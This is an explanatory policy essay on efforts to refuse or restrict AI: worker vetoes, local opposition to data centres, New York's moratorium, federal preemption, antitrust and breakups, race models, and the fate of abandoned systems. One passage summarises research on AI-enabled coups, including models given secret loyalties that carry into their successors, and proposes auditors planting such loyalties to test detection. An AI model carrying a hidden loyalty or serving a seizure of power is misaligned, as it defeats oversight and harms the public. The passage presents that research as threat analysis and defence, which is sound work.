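Some employees want a permanent say instead of having to protest each contract. More than 1,000 Amazon workers signed an open letter in November 2025 that asked the company not to supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation. They also wanted working groups that included non-managers and had real influence over whether and how Amazon used AI. The groups would have an institutional veto if they could stop a project and managers could not overrule them. If they could only advise, they would be closer to ordinary risk management.

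Company executives already have such a veto. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI quickly made its own agreement with the Pentagon. One company can therefore keep itself out of a project, at the cost of some business, without ending the project.

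McQuillan wants workers' and people's councils, not managers, to decide whether an AI system is used. In a 2018 article, *People's Councils for Ethical Machine Learning*, he proposed that the people a system affects should meet, question its assumptions and decide together what to do about it. Workers in a benefits office and the people claiming benefits there might jointly reject fraud-detection software. The staff could then refuse to operate it, which would enforce the decision even if the council had no legal authority.

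In 1976, workers facing job cuts at Lucas Aerospace, a British arms manufacturer, drew up a plan to make about 150 socially useful products, including heat pumps and kidney machines. Management rejected it. The workers had shown they could design an alternative, but the company owned the factories. A people's council would face the same problem unless its members could strike or persuade a government to give its decisions legal force.

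### Why opponents concentrate on data centres

A developer can copy a trained model to another country in hours, but a data centre needs land, water, a building and a large connection to the electricity grid. At least one public body normally has to approve some of these. A company that needs computing capacity quickly loses money while it waits for approval, so even a town that cannot ultimately block the project may be able to bargain.

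The AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) explains how opponents can use this leverage. AI Now published the first version in December 2025 after consulting dozens of community groups, organisers and policymakers, and later added recommendations for the federal government. The toolkit's stated aim is to stop, slow and restrict the building of data centres. It cites a forecast that their share of American electricity use will triple from 4% to 12%, and argues that households are already paying for the expansion through higher bills.

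Opposition to data centres brings together people who disagree about AI. A farmer worried about a well, a family with a rising electricity bill and someone who fears superintelligence can all ask for the same vote at a hearing. This makes the coalition large but easy to divide. If the developer pays for its own power and recycles its water, the farmer and the family may stop objecting, while McQuillan would still object.

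#### Zoning, permits and moratoria

Local governments divide land into zones and list the uses they allow in each. In many places, officials have to approve any project that fits the list, which planners call approval "by right". If the zoning code does not mention data centres, a developer may be able to get one approved under an existing category without a special vote.

AI Now advises towns to make data centres a separate zoning category and require a conditional use permit for each one. The developer has to apply to the zoning board, which can set conditions on things like noise and water and revoke the permit if the operator breaks them. AI Now says the developer should have to prove that the project fits the town's published goals, and the board should reject the project if the developer can't. AI Now wants the same reversal of the burden of proof for AI products.

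The toolkit describes several other measures that towns and counties have used:

| Measure | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Officials may not approve centres in an area or above a certain size | Groton, Connecticut, forbids centres larger than 12,500 square feet |
| Moratorium | Officials stop approving centres for a fixed time, usually to write new rules | Coweta County, Georgia, paused approvals for 180 days |
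| Disclosure | Officials reject a project if they do not know who is behind it | Commissioners in Mooresville, North Carolina, would not support a $30 billion project from an unnamed company |
| Waiting period | A developer cannot immediately resubmit a rejected plan | Atlanta makes developers wait 24 months |

A moratorium may lead to a ban. In 2022, Groton paused approvals of data centres larger than 5,000 square feet for a year, then adopted a permanent limit. AI Now wants moratoria to last at least 180 days, so that residents have time to learn about a project and take part. It also warns that penalties must be large enough to matter. Benton County, Arkansas, fines operators $1,000 for breaking its data centre rules, which is trivial for a company building a billion-dollar facility.

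AI Now ranks moratoria on new data centres seventh of nine state measures by likely effectiveness, well behind ending tax breaks. States can change taxes and electricity rates more easily than they can decide where each data centre goes. Even so, AI Now opens its chapter on states with a moratorium and wants Congress to halt new data centres nationally until public protections are in place.

Land-use rules can block a data centre but do not control how it is used. Amazon's data centres, for example, serve both ordinary businesses and Palantir, a surveillance company that works for US immigration authorities. A county that rejects such a centre to hinder Palantir also denies computing power to hospitals and scientists. AI Now accepts that land-use rules are not enough and wants governments to ban harmful uses of AI as well.

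### New York's moratorium

New York was the first state to put a moratorium on large data centres into effect. Maine's legislature had passed one in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a bill on 4 June. It would have halted certain state permits for a year for any new centre with a peak demand of at least 20 megawatts, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). Her order of 14 July applies only to centres that use, or could use, at least 50 megawatts.

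The law firm Beveridge & Diamond explains the terms of the order in *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. The state's environmental department must stop reviewing applications to build or expand data centres unless the applications were complete by the day of the order. Meanwhile, another agency is writing a general environmental impact statement on how data centres affect electricity, water, air quality, noise and disadvantaged communities. The order does not affect permits from local governments, and it exempts centres used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

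New York's moratorium on new hyperscale data centres can last up to a year. In a press release published by WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Governor Hochul promises to end it once the state has finished its standards, and to let projects that meet them proceed. She also wants to repeal the sales tax exemption for the largest centres and help towns negotiate for local hiring, childcare and money. She has already decided that companies may build, and is using the moratorium to set the conditions. In that respect it resembles risk regulation more than refusal, although it still delays developers.

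The threshold also shows that the order has little to do with AI's capabilities. If each of Nvidia's H100 chips needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, a 50-megawatt centre could run about 33,000 of them. Together, they could reach the computing limit that MIRI researchers proposed for training a model in less than a day. A company could therefore build a centre slightly below New York's threshold and still train a model that MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit.

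However, the order covers a lot of planned electricity use. Projects waiting to connect to New York's grid in May 2026 would have used nearly 12 gigawatts, more than 8 of them from projects that joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) valued the halted development at $10 billion. Business groups objected that the pause could hurt the state's economy.

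Three weeks later Texas, which is much friendlier to the industry, halted approvals as well. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking to connect to the state's grid, citing the risk that demand would exceed supply. But industry leaders praised the audit, and Cobler (2026), in *Texas' data center audit lacks specifics amid industry support*, reported that policy watchers doubted it would do much to curb growth. An audit could help serious developers by removing speculative projects from the queue.

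### Do the projects stop or move?

Opponents have helped to block or delay many data centre projects. Data Center Watch, a project of the security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects that local opposition helped to block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that it helped to delay. In the following three months, the total blocked or delayed was $98 billion. According to AI Now, grassroots opposition had led developers to withdraw or officials to reject at least 13 projects in Indiana by December 2025.

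These totals exaggerate the effect on the industry, because developers often pursue several sites for one project. An executive at Constellation, an electricity company, compared them to fishermen who put many lines in the water. Suppose a developer wants one 500-megawatt centre and applies in four counties. If three reject it, campaigners can truthfully report blocking 1,500 megawatts, but the developer still builds the centre in the fourth. The same practice inflates the queue in New York.

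Some developers, when blocked, have looked for another way to build. Tucson's council rejected Project Blue, a proposed centre linked to Amazon, in August 2025, but the developer carried on without the city's approval. That October, Microsoft abandoned a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another nearby. These cases show that projects can move, but nobody has established how often they do. A study would have to follow each rejected developer for several years and work out which sites it would have built on anyway.

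Whether a company moves depends partly on the cost of waiting. For example, a developer would probably move to the next state if moving cost $50 million and waiting out a one-year moratorium cost $80 million in interest and lost business. If the neighbouring states adopt similar moratoria, the developer has to wait or go further away. AI Now warns that a local moratorium may push construction just across the county line, but says it may also encourage the neighbours to adopt their own. It therefore recommends organising by region.

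If a company moves a planned data centre 50 miles away, residents who only wanted to protect their water have succeeded, but people who oppose large-scale AI have only delayed the project and perhaps made it more expensive. For these opponents, local resistance works only if it spreads so widely that few suitable sites remain.

### The counter-move: preemption

An AI company that loses in many towns and states can ask a higher level of government to overrule them. American law allows this through preemption, in which a national law takes away the power of states or localities to make their own rules. States can do the same to their cities. In many states, for example, a city cannot collect its own sales tax from data centres because the state's exemption also covers local tax.

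In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked most state and local regulation of AI for ten years. Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability* argues that it would also have prevented local limits on AI data centres. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a national law, but told his advisers to leave most rules about data centre infrastructure out of the proposal.

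#### The Great American AI Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, the day New York's legislature passed its moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would freeze state laws for three years and require the most powerful laboratories to open up their models. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic would face audits twice a year.

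The freeze would apply to state and local rules on how companies develop AI models. Trahan's office said the freeze would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. States could not ban the development of superintelligence during those three years. Ordinary zoning rules would probably survive because they regulate buildings, and so would union contracts, because they are private agreements. The draft therefore threatens people who want states to ban kinds of AI more than it threatens people fighting a data centre.

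Under the bargain, companies would get one set of rules instead of as many as 50, and the public would get national oversight of the strongest models, which most states do not provide. But industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. More than 200 legislators from 42 states signed a letter against any preemption of state AI laws, and Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) quotes a civil rights campaigner who objected that the draft left out protections against discrimination. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

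Congress has not passed it. In July, House members introduced a separate bill that included the draft's audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Senate negotiators produced a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Refusers would gain a national authority that could block models, but they could no longer rely on the state legislatures where they have had more success. Neither plan was near a vote in mid-September. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections and will take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could still bring a federal standard.

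#### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress did agree on energy. The Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026. *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) reported its final approval on 1 December. The act speeds up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other infrastructure, and directs federal regulators to make large data centres pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need.

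Senator Martin Heinrich, a sponsor of the BAAJA bill, estimates that data centres could contribute about $55 billion to transmission costs over ten years, roughly $35 billion more than under existing policy. Edwards (2026), in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*, explains that states could use the revenue to reduce other customers' bills. Environmental groups dislike the bill's provisions for faster permits, which they fear will lead to more gas-powered centres, as Chow (2026) reports in *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway' to the AI Data Center*.

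The act addresses complaints about electricity bills, which bring many residents to hearings, while making it easier to supply data centres with power. It could therefore weaken local opposition without overruling any town, leaving residents who object to noise, water use or AI itself with fewer allies.

### Who may decide?

Critics of local resistance argue that it gives a small group a veto over something a much larger public may want. A few hundred residents can block a data centre that would serve hospitals in another state. A union can protect its members' jobs by denying customers a cheaper or better service. The engineers who opposed Project Maven had no mandate to set American defence policy, whereas voters had elected the government that wanted the programme.

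Refusers reply that nobody elected the builders either. Companies often choose a site and negotiate the terms before residents hear about the project. Researchers found that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement, which forbids officials to tell the public about the deal. A hearing in one of these localities adds democratic control to a decision that had almost none.

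This reply shows that companies have no better claim to decide than a town does, but not that a town may decide for everyone. The town's claim is strongest over the burdens its residents would bear, such as noise and lost water. It is much weaker over whether AI should exist, because people elsewhere have as great an interest in that. Similarly, an actor has a strong claim to control a digital copy of her face, but a weaker claim to stop a studio from inventing a character who resembles no real person.

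The objection also applies to some forms of resistance more than others. Unlike a group of engineers, a county board is elected and normally decides how people may use land. New York's moratorium bill passed the Senate by 44 votes to 16 and the Assembly by 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Some Republicans in Congress also defend local authority. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced a bill to restrict companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centres, arguing that residents "are the ones who know what's best for our communities".

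Polls suggest that the builders lack clear public support. In a 2025 survey for Heatmap, a climate news outlet, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby and 42% said they would oppose one. Gallup found the same year that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. None of these questions measured whether people would give up AI products they already use. Someone who opposes a data centre nearby may welcome one in another state.

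That last attitude raises a question of fairness between towns. Places with lawyers, free time and a healthy tax base can turn developers away more easily than places that need the money. In Memphis, residents are fighting pollution from a supercomputer that Elon Musk's xAI built near historically Black neighbourhoods, which had already lived with polluting industry for decades. If wealthier towns win more of these fights, more data centres may end up near neighbourhoods like these. A statewide rule would protect both kinds of town, but it would let voters who live far from a site overrule the people beside it.

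## Would breaking up the AI companies reduce harm?

When a town turns away a data centre, the company that wanted to build it remains as powerful as before. That is one reason many refusers also want to break up the largest AI companies. Many other people who fear AI doubt that this would make people safer. They think a larger number of companies would take more risks, evade inspectors more easily and struggle to slow down together. They also expect China to gain from a breakup.

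The effect of a breakup depends largely on what the government separates. If a court split Google's AI division into three developers, two more companies would be training frontier models. Most of the separations AI Now proposes, such as making Google choose between Gemini and its cloud business, would not change the number of developers.

### Would more rivals race harder?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the fear of a race into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

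- Chance gives each team a level of skill, *c*, anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution always costs speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, runs from 0 (the team does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

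They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The two balance when

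*s* = μ / (*en*)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

An extra team makes every team less careful. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the disaster it would cause by winning, while the advantage it gets from reducing safety stays the same. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

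Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5. Skill matters little when μ is 1 and a lot when μ is 5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
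| Only its own skill | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams reduces the danger in only one row, where each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that situation only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two once μ passes about 3.8. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and they recommend encouraging teams to merge.

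The result depends heavily on the rule that caution slows development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point to self-driving cars as a counterexample in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Uber sold its self-driving unit after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Waymo, which had a better safety record, outlasted both. But car crashes are public, while a customer may never learn that an AI company skipped testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons.

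The model also has no regulator. If inspectors could enforce a legal minimum level of safety, teams could not go below it however many rivals they had. In the model, every new team is as skilled as the old ones, but a real break-up would divide a company's chips and staff.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the model is a weak argument against a modest break-up today. In the simplest version, with μ and *e* equal to 1, adding a sixth team raises the chance of disaster from 80% to 83%, while adding a second raises it from zero to 50%. Someone who takes the model literally should therefore want a single developer. That would be the most concentrated AI industry possible, but the model includes no harm from concentration because its only bad outcome for the world is an accident.

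Laws that separate developers from cloud companies might even reduce the number of teams. Barnett (2026) argues in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* that their partnerships are most likely an efficient division of labour, in which cloud companies supply money and computing and developers build models. If he is right, ending the partnerships would make frontier models more expensive to develop. Barnett considers that a drawback, but someone who refuses to build some AI or worries about a race might welcome it.

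### Inspecting a few companies or many

An agency with 40 inspectors could assign eight to each of five companies but fewer than one to each of 50. With 50 companies, it would also have more offices to visit, more computer systems to learn and more chances to miss a company altogether. This is a serious objection to any policy that widely spreads the ability to train frontier models.

However, regulators do not always inspect large companies well. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets, so American regulators had one domestic manufacturer to watch. They still delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two crashes killed 346 people. The government can also become reluctant to punish a company it cannot do without. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute.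 If there were ten comparable AI developers, a regulator could compare their safety records and suspend one without cutting off hospitals and ministries that depend on AI.

For frontier training, the number of large data centres may matter more than the number of companies, and dividing a company's shares among new owners does not create more data centres. Inspection is much harder for open-weight models, because thousands of people may be running their own copies.

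### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

A company can decide on its own to stop training a model. If it were broken up, stopping could require an agreement between the resulting competitors. Courts treat such agreements with suspicion, and this one might be illegal.

Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen ways in which AI companies might cooperate, including sharing information about safety and setting common standards. The main obstacle in Europe is Article 101(1) of the EU's founding treaties, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and customers may then sue for far more. Article 101(3) exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the restriction. Hua and Belfield conclude that companies can avoid serious problems by structuring their cooperation carefully, but worry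 that legal uncertainty alone could deter them from cooperating.

A joint pause is harder to defend under antitrust law than joint testing. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm, but condemn a few kinds outright, such as price fixing. A pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, one of the practices the Sherman Act of 1890 was meant to stop. A 1984 law on joint research, since expanded, gives companies some protection but excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead wants Congress to allow such restrictions if they are triggered by a specific danger, limited in time and reviewed by outsiders.

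In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that some conversations about slowing AI would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the executives' public statements and does not allege that their safety concerns are fake. The consumers want an injunction and three times their losses.

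Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for a waiver a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because companies that agree to slow down also save money and protect their lead over newcomers.

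In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a safety defence for limiting competition. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, saying that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that agencies may trade competition for safety at all. Most of the experts it quotes opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted official guidance. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on replacements in early 2026. Companies can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security warns that an answer often takes months.

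Another of the Chamber's experts gives antitrust reformers their best answer, which is to regulate AI in advance instead of exempting the companies from antitrust law. A statute that limits training binds every developer without requiring them to agree to anything. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 also show that a company can halt some work on its own. But regulation requires a legislature to act, and Congress has not. According to Lawfare, Anthropic expects it would slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Antitrust law may block that kind of pause until Congress acts.

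### Would China take the lead?

Defenders of the large American companies see their size as a national asset. ITIF's *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025) puts the five biggest companies' research spending at more than $150 billion a year, more than any country spends except the United States and China. The think tank argues that breaking them up would fragment this research when the country needs it most.

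Sitaraman, one of the law professors behind the antimonopoly approach to AI, thinks the argument is backwards. Sitaraman (2020) observed in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* that many of the companies were trying to expand in China instead of competing with it. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple made its phones there. Because China had a policy of sharing civilian technology with its military, such work might end up helping the military. Doing business in China also gave Beijing leverage over a few companies with enormous influence in Washington. Sitaraman argued that if the industry had many companies, some would stay out of China.

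Sitaraman also disputed that the largest companies innovate best. In the 1930s Bell's engineers developed recording devices that could have become answering machines, but its parent company, AT&T, held them back because it feared people would use the telephone less. Japan protected its big electronics companies in the 1980s, while the American government spent more than a decade pursuing IBM under antitrust law. IBM grew cautious, which left room for Microsoft, Apple and others. Sitaraman proposed pairing break-ups with public spending on research, so that smaller companies would not have to pay for all of it. His answer to ITIF is much weaker without that spending.

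Part of this case is out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China. The worry about entanglement applies better to Nvidia, which has lobbied to sell more chips there. The argument about innovation does not depend on ties to China, and it also has conservative supporters. Ellis and Frederick (2022), in *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, published by the Heritage Foundation, urged Congress to look past the companies' "self-serving national security arguments".

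The American lead is now short enough for small delays to matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on a common index. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The first public closed model to equal or beat its score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months between open and closed models since January 2026. Both figures may understate the real lead, because laboratories have stronger unreleased models.

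If a break-up delayed every American developer by six months, a Chinese model might well become the best available. Separating cloud companies from developers would probably cause some delay while they moved contracts and staff, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. The three-month public lead can also be used to argue against the giants, since it is small after years of concentrated American spending. Moonshot is a young company that competes with several other Chinese developers, although Alibaba has invested in it.

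The China argument assumes that the country that leads in AI gains and the others lose. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this for superintelligence, which they expect to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so they propose a treaty. Someone who opposes only facial recognition can ignore the race, because a city gains no advantage over China by tracking its own residents.

### When safety controls concentrate power

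Measures to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands can also strengthen the companies that already have it. A ban on releasing model weights, for example, would make everyone rent AI from a few suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies non-proliferation, after the treaty that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, and think these policies would make society more fragile.

They first object that any limit on training needs more intrusive controls as training gets cheaper. If the controls worked for a while, thousands of businesses would depend on the same few models, and one flaw could affect all of them. Defenders would also have less experience with the technology when somebody got round the controls.

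Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to prevent, absorb and recover from harm wherever it comes from. An AI model asked to write a polite email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put much of the defence in email filters and browsers. They would also give defenders the same tools hackers have, so that defenders can find flaws first.

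Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026) presents a hard test of this approach. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before the updated browser reaches its users. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Non-proliferation would have meant preventing GLM's release, which the US government had no power to do. Resilience would mean getting the fixes to users faster. That is practical for a browser but much harder for a hospital's old equipment, and protecting people from a new virus is harder still.

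The worry about control becomes more serious if AI can replace the people a ruler needs. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the protection that such refusals provide in several ways. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally. An insider at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive as those models helped build their successors. A few executives or officials could also have sole use of the best systems for hacking, planning and designing weapons.

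Their remedies include training AI to refuse unlawful orders, letting outsiders search for hidden loyalties, and having governments buy from several developers so that no single one controls the army's systems. These remedies depend on having several strong developers, but not on open access for everyone. This differs from the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and think it unlikely that one system will suddenly become dominant.

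No seizure of power of this kind has happened, but decision-making is already concentrated. Two former American regulators, Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer, consider this concentration a more immediate risk than machines escaping control. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they describe a handful of people who decide how AI behaves and answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. They want an expert federal agency to set rules for these decision-makers. That agency would itself need checks if it could decide who may use the strongest models.

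### What a few could do, or what many could

People who disagree about break-ups usually disagree about who is most dangerous. If 10,000 groups could use a powerful open-weight model, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year, the total risk would be about 1% a year. If only five companies had such a model, and each had a one-in-500 chance per year of using it, or letting a government use it, to seize power, the total risk would also be about 1% a year.

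Someone who believes the first estimate and thinks the second far too high will want few developers, strict licences and no release of weights, while someone who believes the reverse will want to divide control. Better defences could reduce the first danger without restricting anyone, so much depends on whether resilience works. Protection against the second comes from rivals, courts and staff strong enough to resist. A person who takes both seriously might settle for a handful of independent developers under outside inspection, with no cloud company owning any of them. Five or six developers already lead the American industry, so this person would care more about inspecting them and keeping them separate from cloud companies than about splitting them up.

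Some of this disagreement can be tested. If racing is the main problem, we would expect developers to shorten their safety tests when a rival is about to release a model. Inspectors with access to internal schedules could check whether they do. If open weights help attackers more than defenders, successful attacks should increase after each major open-weight release by more than closed models would explain. If defenders keep up, the increase should be small or brief. Auditors could also plant secret loyalties in test models and see how often other teams find them. If those teams often failed, the case against relying on one supplier would be stronger.

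Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of competition depends on what customers want and can see. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) found that garages testing vehicle emissions in New York State were more lenient when they had more competitors nearby, because drivers wanted to pass and other people breathed the fumes. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper and colleagues, 2011) found that after a reform in England let patients choose their hospital, deaths from heart attacks fell faster in places with more competition. The government fixed the prices, so hospitals could not attract patients by charging less.

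AI resembles both cases. A business notices when a coding assistant breaks its software, so competition should make assistants more reliable. But the business will not notice, and may not care, if the same model would help a stranger design a virus. More competition could make that problem worse unless the law sets a minimum standard, as the English government set hospital prices. The comparison is least useful for the largest dangers. Researchers could compare thousands of garages because each bad test did only a little harm, but after a single AI catastrophe or successful coup, there might be no chance to study another.

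## Do decisions not to build AI last?

Many people who share the refusers' worries still think refusal is futile, because someone will build the system anyway. The organisation that refused may change its mind, or another may build the system instead.

Refusing to build a system can reduce harm even if a competitor later builds it, because the refusal causes a delay. Suppose a system would harm 100 people a year. One company decides not to build it, and there is a 70% chance that a competitor releases an equally harmful version a year later. Over five years, the refusal prevents harm to all 100 people in the first year and, on average, to 30% of the 400 people in the next four, for a total of 220 out of 500. The refusal would achieve nothing only if an equally harmful replacement were certain and immediate, and it could increase the harm if the competitor's version were worse.

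The 70% is invented, and the real figure probably varies widely between systems. Two studies of abandoned systems give some idea of what happens after an organisation rejects one.

### What becomes of abandoned systems

Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI controversies, the AIAAIC Repository, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They looked for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal" in the field that records how the organisation responded, and found 143 cases. They removed 52, mostly because no AI system was involved or because the organisation had only changed the system or brought it back. The remaining 91 cases of abandonment, about 4% of the database, date from 2016 to 2025. In 85% of them, the organisation had already released the system.

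The 28 practitioners in their survey described 12 abandoned projects, most of which ended before release. They also described five that went ahead although the respondent thought they should have stopped. The reasons for abandonment were very different in the two samples, and a case could have several:

| Reason | 91 public cases | 12 surveyed projects |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
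| Feedback or resistance | 45–48 | 6 |
| Legal worries | 37–38 | 1 |
| Technical trouble during development | 23–26 | 11 |
| Priorities or support inside the organisation | 3–10 | 8 |
| Shortages of money, skill or computing power | 4 | 6 |

The ranges appear because the paper's text and summary table give slightly different counts. A larger problem is that the database collects public controversies, so it contains many released systems that drew complaints and few projects that a company dropped quietly. The survey covered only 12 of those quiet decisions. Stated reasons can also mislead. Critics accused Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, of spreading misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of keeping it running.

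Still, the difference between the samples matters for how long a decision lasts. A company that drops a project for lack of data or staff may resume when it has them, and several practitioners said their organisations would reconsider if that happened. In three of the projects, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to have the work done outside, so deciding not to build AI did not always mean doing without it.

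Chappidi and Singh call the return of abandoned systems "a likely outcome". Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, then resumed testing in Pittsburgh. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue, which sells hiring software, removed facial analysis from its product and kept selling the rest. Chappidi and Singh do not report how often systems return, since they left returned systems out of the 91 cases and did not count them separately.

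Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, traced 40 campaigns against harmful systems. At least one organisation had abandoned the system in 24 of them. They chose cases with plenty of public documentation, so 24 out of 40 is not a success rate. They found six stages, which can overlap, repeat or be missing:

1. **Discovery:** people learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before the public knew.
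2. **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a proposed algorithm would do to their care.
3. **Dissemination:** critics spread the evidence. Oregon decided to stop using a tool that screened reports of child abuse two weeks after an Associated Press story.
4. **Dialogue:** the owner responds. An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about harmful advice from its chatbot, then retracted the accusation.
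5. **Decision:** the owner repairs, keeps or abandons the system, or a court or legislature ends it.
6. **Death:** the owner shuts the system down and sometimes compensates people. The Dutch government paid €30,000 to families whom an algorithm had falsely accused of benefit fraud.

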